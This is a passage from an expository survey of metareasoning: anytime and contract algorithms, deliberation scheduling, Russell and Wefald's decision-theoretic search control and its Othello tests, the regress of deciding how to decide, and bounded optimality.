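Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts down objects at irregular intervals. Once an object appears, the robot must identify it and react before it reaches the end of the belt. Spending more time on the image makes a correct classification more likely. A program that always needs four seconds is useless when the robot has only three and wastes the extra time when it has ten, whereas an anytime algorithm can use whatever time is available.

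To divide its time well, the robot needs a performance profile, a record of how much a procedure's answer is expected to improve with running time. For bounded conditioning, the profile describes how fast the bounds narrow. Dean and Boddy considered profiles of several shapes. Some procedures produce nothing until a fixed time, when they deliver their full value, while others improve at a constant rate. Many have diminishing returns, so each extra second adds less than the one before.

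Suppose the robot has three seconds to classify two equally important objects before both reach the end of the belt. With no computation, it would classify each correctly half the time. The first, second and third seconds spent on object A would raise its chance of being right by 20, 15 and 5 percentage points, and those spent on object B would raise it by 12, 8 and 5. The robot should spend two seconds on A and one on B, because the three largest gains are 20, 15 and 12. Dean and Boddy gave a scheduling algorithm that allocates time this way in small slices and also handles objects with different deadlines. They assumed that the responses to different objects are independent and that the scheduling itself takes almost no time.

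In this example, the deadline determines when planning stops. Dean and Boddy also described a case in which the robot has to decide when to stop planning, to minimize the total time it spends planning and acting. It should stop when another second of planning would save less than a second of action. For example, suppose a delivery robot's best route would take 60 seconds after one second of planning, 50 after two, 46 after three and 45.5 after four. The totals are 61, 52, 49 and 49.5 seconds, so it should stop planning after three seconds.

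This stopping point is unusually easy to justify because the time spent thinking and the time a better route saves can be compared directly. In the ventilator case, someone has to compare time with a risk of death.

More deliberation can also make a decision worse. Dean and Boddy noted that the world may change while a robot thinks, so its observations go out of date. If the robot collects its data later, it doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but it has less time to plan. It therefore also has to decide when to stop observing and start planning.

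### The factor of four

Some procedures must be given a time limit in advance to produce a useful answer. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, call these contract algorithms, in contrast to interruptible algorithms, which can return an answer at any moment. A contract algorithm might use its time limit to choose how finely to divide a map before planning a route. Given ten minutes, it may produce an excellent route, but if it is stopped after nine, it may have no route. Contract algorithms are often easier to design than interruptible ones.

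In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein suggested a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The program runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it with a limit of 2 units, 4, 8, and so on. If someone interrupts, the program returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

An interruption is worst just before a run ends, when the program has used almost all the time it needs but has no answer.

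| Run in progress | Time when it would end | Longest finished run | Time divided by longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, a run of length 2<sup>*k*</sup> would end at time 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1, and the longest finished run before it has length 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The ratio is

(2<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1) / 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> = 4 − 1/2<sup>*k*−1</sup>

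which approaches 4 but never reaches it. So once the first run has finished, the program always has an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would have produced in a quarter of the elapsed time. In the worst case, about half of the time goes on the unfinished run and a quarter on short runs whose answers the program no longer needs.

Doubling is also the best growth rate. If each run is *c* times as long as the last, the worst-case ratio approaches *c*²/(*c* − 1), which is 4 when *c* is 2 and 4.5 when *c* is either 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved that no sequence of runs on one processor can achieve a ratio below 4, even if its growth rate varies. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best possible ratio falls to about 2.6 with two processors, and it approaches 1 as the number of processors increases.

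The factor of four applies to time rather than quality, so if an algorithm makes most of its progress early, its answer after a quarter of the time may be nearly as good as its answer after all of it. The guarantee is useful because the program doesn't need to know the deadline or the performance profile. Zilberstein and colleagues also showed, in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, that a program can choose a better sequence if it knows how likely different deadlines are. The doubling method ensures that a program has a reasonable answer when something else stops it, but it cannot determine when the program should stop.

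### Deciding when to check progress

With a performance profile and a cost of time, a program can choose its running time before it starts. This works well if the algorithm always improves its answer at about the same rate. If the answer sometimes improves unusually fast or stops improving, the program can do better by monitoring its progress. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) presents a method for deciding both when to check progress and when to stop.

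Their method uses a more detailed performance profile, which gives the probability of reaching each level of quality after some further time, given the current quality of the program's answer. The simplest way to use it is to compare stopping now with running for one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this single-step rule is optimal if the comparison takes almost no time and if, once another step stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. The second condition holds when the expected gains shrink as quality rises and each further minute of delay does at least as much harm as the last. It fails in the ventilator example above, where 36 seconds of computing is not worth the delay but 72 seconds is. Horvitz had noticed the same problem with bounded conditioning and suggested looking further ahead.

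Hansen and Zilberstein's solution is to work backwards from the last moment at which the program could stop, much as Simon's house seller worked backwards from the last day. The value of having an answer of quality *q* at time *t* is the larger of two quantities:

V(*q*, *t*) = max{ U(*q*, *t*), Σ<sub>*q′*</sub> Pr(*q′* | *q*, Δ*t*) V(*q′*, *t* + Δ*t*) }

U(*q*, *t*) is the value of stopping now, including the loss from delay. The sum is the expected value of running for another interval Δ*t* and then choosing optimally. The program can calculate the best choice for every combination of quality and time in advance and store the results in a table, so while running it only has to look up whether to continue.

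Checking progress can also take time. A program may have to simulate a robot's plan, for example, to find out how good it is. When checking does take time, the program should decide how long to run before the next check, or whether to run for a set time and stop without checking.

Suppose a program has a plan worth 50 and can improve it for up to two minutes, at a cost of 2 per minute. In each minute it has a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 60, which it cannot improve further. If it runs for one minute and stops, it can expect 55 − 2 = 53. If it runs for two minutes without checking, it has a 75% chance of finding the better plan and can expect 57.5 − 4 = 53.5. If it checks after the first minute for free, it can stop when it has found the better plan and continue when it has not, which gives

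0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 51 = 54.5.

The check is therefore worth 1. The program should check after one minute if doing so loses less than 1 in value, and run for both minutes without checking if it loses more.

The method works only if the program can judge the quality of its current answer. Hansen and Zilberstein illustrate the difficulty with the travelling salesman problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A program can easily measure the length of its current route, but not how much longer it is than the best one. The shortest route might be 100 miles in one case and 250 in another, so a route of 260 miles could be far from the best or close to it. The program usually has to estimate the difference, for example by using a lower limit on the length of any route. Dennett's planner was worse off because he had no way to score Three Mile Island at all.

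### Predicting progress during the run

To build a performance profile, researchers often have to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks. The profile may also fit a new problem poorly, because it averages over many different ones. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, avoided this work by having the program predict its progress from the current run. The program fits a curve to the quality of its answers so far and extends the curve to predict the quality of later ones. It stops if no later answer is predicted to be enough better to justify the extra time.

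On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, this method lost an average of 1.1% to 1.6% of the best achievable value, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's table-based method. Their method is optimal if the performance profile is accurate, but a profile built from other problems is only an approximation. Looking only one step ahead was much worse with either kind of prediction, losing 14% to 57% on average. Later researchers, including some of the same group, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices work best. Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, trained a program to adjust the planner's settings as well as decide when to stop it.

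These methods still need someone to supply the cost of time. In their experiments, Svegliato and his co-authors chose costs that would make the stopping decision difficult, since a very high cost would stop the algorithm immediately and a very low one would let it run to the end. They also tried several costs on a real robot that had to cross an office full of boxes. The robot took a dangerous route between the boxes when they set a high cost of time, but planned for longer and took a safer route around them when the cost was low.

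## 1988–1991: Russell and Wefald's rule for choosing and ending search

The methods of Horvitz and of Dean and Boddy mostly determine how long to run a procedure. A game-playing program can control its search more closely, because it can choose each of the thousands of small steps separately. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how a program should choose these steps. In 1968, I. J. Good had proposed controlling chess search in a similar way, but Russell and Wefald derived formulas that a program could calculate during play, and tested them. Their fullest accounts are the article *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) and the book *Do the Right Thing* (1991).

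In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each search step as a decision, like a move on the board, and measured its value on the same scale as the outcome of the game. Schut and Wooldridge, in their survey *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, call this "discrete deliberation scheduling" because at every moment the agent either deliberates or acts.

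*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) sets out the stopping rule as a loop. The program keeps taking the search step with the highest net value until no step has a positive net value, then makes the move that currently looks best. The same calculation therefore determines where to search and when to stop.

### What a search step is worth

Suppose the program's best move so far has an estimated value of α, and a search step would give it a new estimate, *x*, for a rival move. If *x* turns out lower than α, the program plays the move it would have played anyway and gains nothing. If *x* is higher, it switches and gains *x* − α. The expected benefit of the step is the average of these gains:

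E(Δ) = ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p*(*x*) (*x* − α) d*x*

Here *p*(*x*) describes how likely each new estimate is. The integral starts at α because lower estimates contribute nothing. Suppose α is 10 and the new estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 14. The program then has a 40% chance of switching and gains 2 on average when it does, so the step is worth 0.8 before accounting for the time it takes.

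A step that examines the current best move is useful because it may show that the move is worse than the second-best one. If the second-best move is worth β, the benefit is the integral of *p*(*x*)(β − *x*) over all values of *x* below β.

The probabilities in these formulas describe the program's estimate of a move's value after the step, rather than the move's true value. Frank, in *Rational partial state-graph search*, counts this among Russell and Wefald's main insights. A step that is certain to leave the estimate unchanged is worthless, even if it is entirely unclear whether the move wins. Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS\*, used statistics from the game to predict how estimates would change. These statistics compared a position's score with the score of the best position one move later.

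A step can also be very informative without being worth much. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a program that always takes the most informative step may obtain only a tiny fraction of the available benefit. Suppose two moves are equally likely to be the better one, by 0.01 either way, and one step would settle which is better. That step provides one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, but is worth only 0.005. Another step has a 1% chance of revealing a move that is better by 50. It provides about a twelfth as much information on average, but is worth 0.5.

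The cost side of the rule is simpler. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of the book's theoretical chapter, explains that Russell and Wefald subtracted a cost of time that depends only on how long the computation lasts. This suits a board game, where the clock runs at the same speed whichever move the player is considering. It would not suit Horvitz's ventilator case, where delay harmed a patient in respiratory failure but not one who was breathing adequately.

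### Why the search is deeper in some places

Suppose the best move is worth 10, each search step lowers the final value by 0.05, and the program can examine any of five rival moves. As in MGSS\*, each move's new estimate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on its present estimate. The standard deviation measures how far a step typically shifts the estimate.

| Rival's present estimate | Standard deviation | Benefit of one step |
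|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0001 |

The program should search the second move first, although the first is closer to the lead. It should skip the last two for now, because searching them would bring less benefit than the time is worth. It recalculates after each step, so it will probably stop searching a move that has just fallen from 8 to 5, but it will continue with one that has risen to 9.9.

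Under this rule, no one has to set a search depth. The program may search one line of play ten moves ahead, because that line's estimated value keeps crossing that of the leading move, and search only one move ahead elsewhere. If there is only one legal move, searching has no value, so the program plays it immediately.

Most positions in a game tree lie several moves below the program's current choice, and a change in their value often doesn't affect that choice. The program assumes that it will choose the highest value on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose again that the best move is worth 10. If the program makes a different move, the opponent has two replies, worth 4 and 7 to the program. The opponent will choose the first reply, so the program's move is worth 4.

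Searching further after the second reply cannot help, because the opponent can still choose the first and limit the program to 4. Searching only after the first cannot help either. Even if the value there rose to 100, the opponent would choose the second and limit the program to 7, which is less than 10. But if the second reply left the program with 13, the first would be worth searching, with a gain of up to 3.

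Russell turned this reasoning into four tests for a position that lies below a rival move:

- Its parent position must have passed the tests, unless the parent is the present position.
- If the program is to move there, the position must be the opponent's best reply so far.
- If the opponent is to move there, the position's value must still be able to rise above what the program could get by choosing differently earlier in the line.
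- An unlimited rise in its value must be enough to lift the rival move above the current best move.

In the example, the position after the second reply fails the second test, and the position after the first reply fails the last test. Every position below them then fails the first test, which eliminates whole branches without further calculation.

Game programs already used a related shortcut, alpha-beta search. If an alpha-beta program has found a move worth 10, and then finds that the opponent's reply to another move would limit its value to at most 7, it skips the remaining replies to the second move. It reaches the same decision as a full search to the same depth. But it doesn't weigh the benefit of searching a branch against the time it takes, and in its basic form it searches every branch it can't rule out to a depth set by the programmer.

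MGSS\* had lost some of alpha-beta's savings, because each of its steps examined every possible next move from a position. In his 1990 paper, Russell introduced a version called MGSS2 that examines them one at a time. It therefore needs to estimate the value of a position from only some of the opponent's replies. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability that any one reply has a value of at most *x*, the probability that the lowest of *n* independent replies does is

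1 − (1 − *Q*(*x*))<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the opponent has four replies, each equally likely to leave the program with anything from 0 to 10, and the first one examined leaves it with 2. The position is then worth about 1.5 on average, because one of the other three may be even worse. If 1.5 is far too low to affect the choice, the program does not need to examine the other replies.

### The single-step assumption

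*Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that Russell and Wefald defined the full value of a computation as the improvement it brings if the program continues in the best possible way afterwards, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. Tuisov points out that calculating this value exactly is generally as hard as the original search. Liu describes two simplifications that Russell and Wefald used to avoid this. In what they called a meta-greedy approach, the program compares individual computation steps instead of whole sequences. Under their single-step assumption, it values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards. In many of their calculations, they also assumed that a step changes the estimate of only one of the current moves.

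The single-step assumption can fail in the ambulance dispatcher's case. She values sending crew A at 10 and crew B at 8. Suppose she can check two things about B's route, such as road closures and traffic, and each check is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate of B by 1.5. After one check, B will be worth 9.5 or 6.5. She would send A in either case, so the check has no value under the single-step assumption, and she sends A without checking.

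If both checks go well, however, B will be worth 11. This happens a quarter of the time and gains 1, so the two checks together have an expected benefit of 1/4. She also doesn't have to make the second check if the first goes badly. She makes one check half the time and two the other half, for an average of 1.5. If each costs *c*, the plan is worth

1/4 − 1.5*c*

which is positive whenever *c* is less than 1/6. At a cost of 0.1 per check, for example, she gives up an expected gain of 0.1 by stopping at the start. If she had to commit to both checks in advance, they would be worthwhile only at a cost of less than 1/8 each, so some of the plan's value comes from being able to stop halfway.

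The single-step rule would have worked after a good first check, but she never reaches that point. With B at 9.5, a second check would have a benefit of 0.5, and following the rule, she would make it.

The same thing happens in a game when the values of two positions have to change before the program would switch moves, as with the replies worth 4 and 7. Frank notes that MGSS\* had to stop searching once no single position could change its choice. The problem is common in Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many partly random games. If two moves have been tried in 100 games each, and one has won 60 and the other 50, no single extra game can put the second ahead. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the single-step value of another trial is often zero for this reason, even when a batch of trials would be worth running.

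In their 1989 paper, Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general." Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that the best possible policy continues computing whenever the single-step rule does. An agent with accurate probabilities can therefore follow the rule when it favors continuing, but may need to look further ahead when it favors stopping.

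The single-step assumption also weakens the claim that the stopping point is not arbitrary. If the dispatcher stops at the start, her only reason for not planning two checks is that her method could not consider them together, which is not a good reason.

### The Othello results

Russell and Wefald tested their programs on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In 1989 they reported that MGSS\* soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions. In 1990 Russell gave these results for MGSS2, again with the same evaluation function on both sides.

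| Alpha-beta search depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Alpha-beta examined nearly 5 times as many positions as MGSS2 at depth 2 and about 61 times as many at depth 6. If the counts are totals for each tournament and each side made about 30 moves per game, MGSS2 examined roughly 320 positions per move in the depth-6 tournament and alpha-beta examined roughly 19,000. The larger saving at depth 6 is consistent with MGSS2 avoiding irrelevant branches, since a deeper search has many more of them.

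Eight games are too few to show that MGSS2 was the stronger player. If two players were equal, a given one would still win at least six of eight games about 14% of the time. The saving in positions examined is much harder to attribute to luck, though MGSS2 might have needed to examine more positions to match alpha-beta reliably over a long series. Russell called the results preliminary.

He also adjusted the cost of time for each tournament until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent. This was a reasonable way to find out how much search MGSS2 needed, but it made the total amount of search depend on a number set by hand. The formula only determined how to distribute that search among the possible moves. For the cost of time not to be arbitrary, the program would have had to derive it from the rules of the contest. If a player has thirty minutes for a whole game, for instance, the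 cost of using a minute now is whatever the player loses by having one minute less for later moves.

### Searching for a route

Russell and Wefald also applied the rule to problems with no opponent, such as finding a short route. A standard method for these problems is A\*, which repeatedly examines the position with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. A\* continues until it has a complete solution, which may take too long. The computer scientist Richard Korf's RTA\* (real-time A\*) instead searches to a preset depth, makes one move and searches again. Russell and Wefald replaced the preset depth with their stopping rule and called the result DTA\*, for decision-theoretic A\*.

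Its method depends on a special feature of these problems. If *h* never overestimates the remaining cost and is consistent from one position to the next, searching further along a route can raise its estimated cost but never lower it. Prasangsit (1999) explains in a summary of *Do the Right Thing* that the program can therefore switch to a different move only if it finds that the current best move is more expensive than it looked. Searching below any other move cannot make that move look better.

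Suppose the best first move leads to three unfinished routes with estimated costs of 20, 21 and 23, and the second-best move has an estimated cost of 22. The program will switch moves only if the estimates for the first two routes both rise above 22. DTA\* first searches the route whose estimate is least likely to rise that far, usually the one at 20 because it has furthest to rise. If that estimate stays at 20, the program need not search the route at 21. Prasangsit calls this hardest-first search. When two routes have the same total estimate, DTA\* usually starts with the one that has less distance left to estimate, since a large error is less likely there.

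Russell and Wefald compared DTA\* with a simplified version of RTA\* on the 15-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle), robot path planning and a problem in computer vision. Russell later wrote that their programs for such problems and for games had performed well. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that DTA\*'s utility estimates cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory. If so, good test results show that DTA\* is a useful approximation, but not that it stops searching when an ideally rational agent would.

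### Why leading programs kept alpha-beta

A program can examine far fewer positions and still take longer to choose a move. Frank makes this point about MGSS\*, which did much better than alpha-beta for a given number of positions but not necessarily for a given amount of computing time. Given the ratios of positions examined in Russell's Othello tests, MGSS2 would have been faster than alpha-beta at depth 6 only if it spent less than about 61 times as long on each position. At depth 2, the limit was less than 5 times as long.

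Valuing a search step took a lot of calculation, because the program had to work out how a change in one position would affect every position above it, then average over all the changes that might occur. Russell acknowledged that his general formula was not easy to calculate during play, so MGSS2 used simplified formulas and tables prepared in advance. Frank adds that doubling the size of MGSS\*'s search tree more than doubled its running time. Alpha-beta, by contrast, mostly compares numbers. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, the chess computer Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second by 1997. That is one every five nanoseconds on average, which left almost no time to decide whether each position was worth examining.

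Programmers had also made alpha-beta much more efficient. It saves most when it examines the best move first, since this lets it skip more of the others. With *w* moves in every position and an even search depth of *d*, perfect ordering reduces the number of final positions from *w*<sup>*d*</sup> to

2*w*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1

For ten moves at each position and a depth of six, this is 1,999 positions instead of a million. In *New Advances in Alpha-Beta Searching*, Schaeffer and Plaat found that when their chess program Phoenix could skip moves at a position, the first move it tried was enough to allow this at least about 90% of the time. They also cite chess programs whose search trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the smallest possible size. The programs achieved this partly by first searching to a shallow depth to find good moves, and by storing results in case the same position came up again by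 another route.

Schaeffer and Plaat studied SSS\*, another rival to alpha-beta, whose apparent advantage largely disappeared when both methods had the same improvements. They concluded that comparisons with textbook versions of alpha-beta were "of no value for the real world." Their warning also applies to MGSS2, because Russell compared it with a standard alpha-beta search. MGSS2 could still have a real advantage, though, because a program may search close to the smallest possible tree for a depth of six and still waste time by searching every remaining branch that far.

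The leading programs reduced this waste with less computation, by searching weak moves less deeply and strong ones more deeply. Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello used a method called ProbCut, which skips a deep search when a shallow one indicates that the deeper result is unlikely to matter. Buro reports in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* that Logistello dominated computer Othello for several years and beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. ProbCut has a similar purpose to Russell and Wefald's relevance tests, but does not require a program to put a value on every step.

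Eric Baum and Warren Smith developed a more sophisticated successor to MGSS\* that dropped the single-step assumption. Frank thought it had all the advantages of Russell and Wefald's approach without the problems he had identified, but Schaeffer and Plaat listed it among the methods that were promising in theory but unproven in practice.

Russell expected larger gains in games with more possible moves, such as Go. Alpha-beta did fail in Go, but the programs that succeeded used Monte Carlo tree search. Like MGSS\*, these programs concentrated on promising moves, but they usually chose trials with a formula designed for slot machines, where every trial is a real bet. Hay and colleagues point out that such formulas don't determine when to stop, so the program needs another way to decide when to stop searching and play.

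Russell and Wefald's rule accounts for the time a search step takes, but not for the time the program spends calculating whether to take it. If that calculation takes longer than the step, it may be better just to take the step. Russell suggested that a program could instead learn the value of different types of computation from experience, by recording how much each had improved its decisions. He and Wefald had already begun to test this in 1989.

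## 1991–2015: The regress of deciding how to decide, and bounded optimality

Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes thought. The ambulance dispatcher can ask whether checking the road closures is worth the delay, but her patient waits while she works that out. To be consistent, she should first ask whether working it out is worth the delay, and that takes time too. Every stopping rule of this kind therefore seems to need another stopping rule.

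By 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage had noticed that decision theory treats people as if they knew everything that follows from what they know. Someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π should therefore compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman (1991) offered a solution in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, while the subtitle of Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) asked whether there was a regress problem. People do stop somewhere, and in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin says the problem is to explain what would make stopping there rational.

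### Regresses that settle down

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if intelligent action required intelligent planning, the planning would require planning of its own, and so on forever, which he thought reduced the idea to absurdity. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replied that the regress is vicious only if the levels of planning keep overturning one another's decisions. If one level recommends the same decision as every level after it, the agent can stop there and lose nothing.

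The stakes also tend to shrink from one level to the next. Suppose the dispatcher could lose 2 by sending the wrong crew, 0.2 by checking the closures needlessly, and 0.02 by needlessly considering whether to check. If considering any of these questions loses her 0.05, the third cannot be worth her time. But this helps her only if she already knows roughly what is at stake at each level, because having to calculate the stakes would restart the regress.

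Mongin's example of a vicious regress, adapted from a 1988 paper he wrote with Bernard Walliser, is a firm that has to decide how much to produce at each possible wage. The firm pays programmers to find the best output, but the original problem leaves out their pay. Once the firm includes that expense, it has a larger problem that also costs money to solve, and the same thing happens at every level, so no level of the calculation includes its own cost.

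Suppose the best output is 100 units at a wage of $20 and 80 units at $30, and a rule that covers both wages costs more to program than a rule with only one output. At the second level, the firm should replace the full rule with "always make 100" when the wage is $20 and "always make 80" when it is $30. But this policy also distinguishes between two wages, so the firm should replace it at the third level, and the process never ends. Mongin concludes that optimizing can be positively irrational.

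This case is too weak to support that conclusion. The rules never converge, but if all the one-output rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at $20 and 80 at $30 whichever level it stops at. The regress would matter if counting the programmers' pay kept changing the output. Mongin shows that nothing in the theory prevents such changes from one level to the next, though his simplest proof doesn't require them. He also acknowledges that the wage affects costs at every level of his model, and that the regress would be completely different if the wage did not.

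### Lipman's complete list

Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and an option whose value is hard to compute. The second option might pay nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number and knows what a prime is, so he already has all the information he needs to work out the answer. If he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, an instant, free answer would be worth $50 to him, because it would raise his expected payoff from $100 to $150.

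The agent could try to compute the answer, but he may not know whether his calculator can handle the number. He could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but he may not know how much those would help. Lipman starts with the agent's possible actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. Lipman asks whether this list is ever complete, meaning it contains every way the agent could reduce his uncertainty about anything on it.

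The finite levels generally don't include every procedure an agent might follow. For example, a procedure that uses one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore continued the list beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He proved that the list eventually becomes complete, as long as no single computation can resolve too much of the agent's uncertainty at once. Lipman assumes that the agent then takes whichever option seems best.

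This is a good defence of economists who describe people as making the best of limited abilities, since it shows that the description need not be contradictory, but it offers little help to the dispatcher. The economist, not the agent, works through the levels, and the proof doesn't show how to construct the list. What seems best to the agent may also be completely wrong. Someone who gives up on the 500-digit number because he underestimates his calculator still counts as choosing optimally. Lipman also notes that no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

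Lipman also points out that an agent's view of a problem can depend on how someone presents it. An agent reading a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the first is clearly worse than the second, but he may not notice if the better strategy is in row 20,000. The order of the list could therefore change the outcome of his deliberation, even though it has nothing to do with his aims.

### A cheap calculation at the top

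Engineers took the more practical approach of making the highest level of reasoning so quick that nobody needs to question it. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) divided an agent's time into three parts: solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and deciding how to split the time between the other two. They designed the third part to take a small, constant amount of time.

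In their simplest case, the agent only has to decide how long to run. Its answer is worth 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> after *t* seconds, where *k* measures how fast the answer improves, and each second of delay costs *c*. The agent should stop when the answer is improving at a rate of exactly *c* per second, which happens at

*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

If *k* is 0.1 and the cost of delay, *c*, is 0.04, it should run for 9.16 seconds. If *c* doubles to 0.08, it should run for 2.23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese allowed a hundredth of a second for this calculation, because the program only has to put two numbers into a formula.

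Planning can make the solving faster. Suppose an agent needs an answer worth 90% of the full value, which takes 23 seconds without planning when *k* is 0.1. If each second of planning raises *k* by 0.1, the agent should plan for 3.8 seconds and solve for 4.8, for a total of 8.6 seconds. It should not plan at all if each second of planning raises *k* by only 0.004.

The regress ends here because Horvitz and Breese did the mathematics in advance. This works well if the curve is accurate, but the program never checks this, and someone had to decide how much effort to spend measuring the curve. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises a more general objection. An agent that subtracts a penalty for the effort of evaluating each option has a new set of values to evaluate, which also takes effort. Metareasoning can therefore help allocate resources in advance, but "ultimately falls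 short" as a full account of limited rationality.

### The difficulty of choosing what to think about

The top level can use little computation only if its problem is easy or a rough answer is good enough. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even simple versions of the problem can be very hard. The first two versions they studied are NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved them could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

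In the first, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. The extra hour changes the entire plan, so the company cannot build it up an hour at a time, the way Dean and Boddy's robot did. The problem is easy if each extra hour saves less than the one before, but algorithms often violate this condition because they start with a setup phase that produces nothing.

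The second problem is deciding which options to examine. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig.

| Choice | Chance of success | Value if successful | Time to test the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't dig | – | 1 | – |

Digging without success is worth nothing. The tests for silver and copper are always right, while the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first, then test for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold. Comparing plans is manageable with three sites, but the number of plans grows very quickly as sites are added.

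In the third problem, a robot finds a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can safely climb down a staircase, worth 2, or jump over a hole, worth 1, but a mistake would destroy it. It can ask whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap. With time for only one test, it should ask whether it is indoors, but with time for two, it should drop the object first, even though that test could never be enough on its own. An agent that always chooses the best single test would therefore start with the wrong one when it has time for two. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, a category computer scientists believe to be harder still.

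These results are about finding exact answers in the hardest cases, so they do not rule out good approximations. Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend them as an argument against metareasoning.

A 2015 result seems more encouraging. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues considered agents such as a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. They treated thinking as one of the rover's possible actions, and described its situation by both its position and the state of its planning program. At each moment, the rover either thinks or takes the action its current plan recommends. They proved that finding the best policy for this combined problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem.

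They nevertheless called optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical." It takes appreciably longer than ordinary planning, so the rover would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again. Setting up the combined problem might require running the planner to the end, and by then there would be no decision left about when to stop. The rover would also have to know in advance how the planner would progress.

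Lin and colleagues therefore returned to the single-step assumption. Their program used the improvement from its last round of thinking to estimate the value of another round. They tested it on a 100 by 100 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal in strong winds. When the agent could think without moving, the program did better, without tuning, than simple policies such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds and then acting. In another test, the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought, and the nearly optimal policy was to think for one to three rounds at the start and never again. The metareasoning program often did well, but it sometimes got stuck thinking in unfamiliar places, which worsened its average performance.

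Looking several rounds ahead did not help, because errors in the predictions accumulated. A more sophisticated stopping rule can therefore perform worse than a simple one, even ignoring the time needed to calculate it.

### Judging whole programs

If a fixed number of rounds sometimes beats an elaborate calculation, it makes sense to judge a way of thinking by its results. This is the idea behind bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian distinguish from three other notions of rationality.

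| Notion | What the agent must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant | Choosing takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it started | The answer may come too late |
| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best computations and action for each decision | Choosing computations takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program for its machine and environment | Someone has to find that program |

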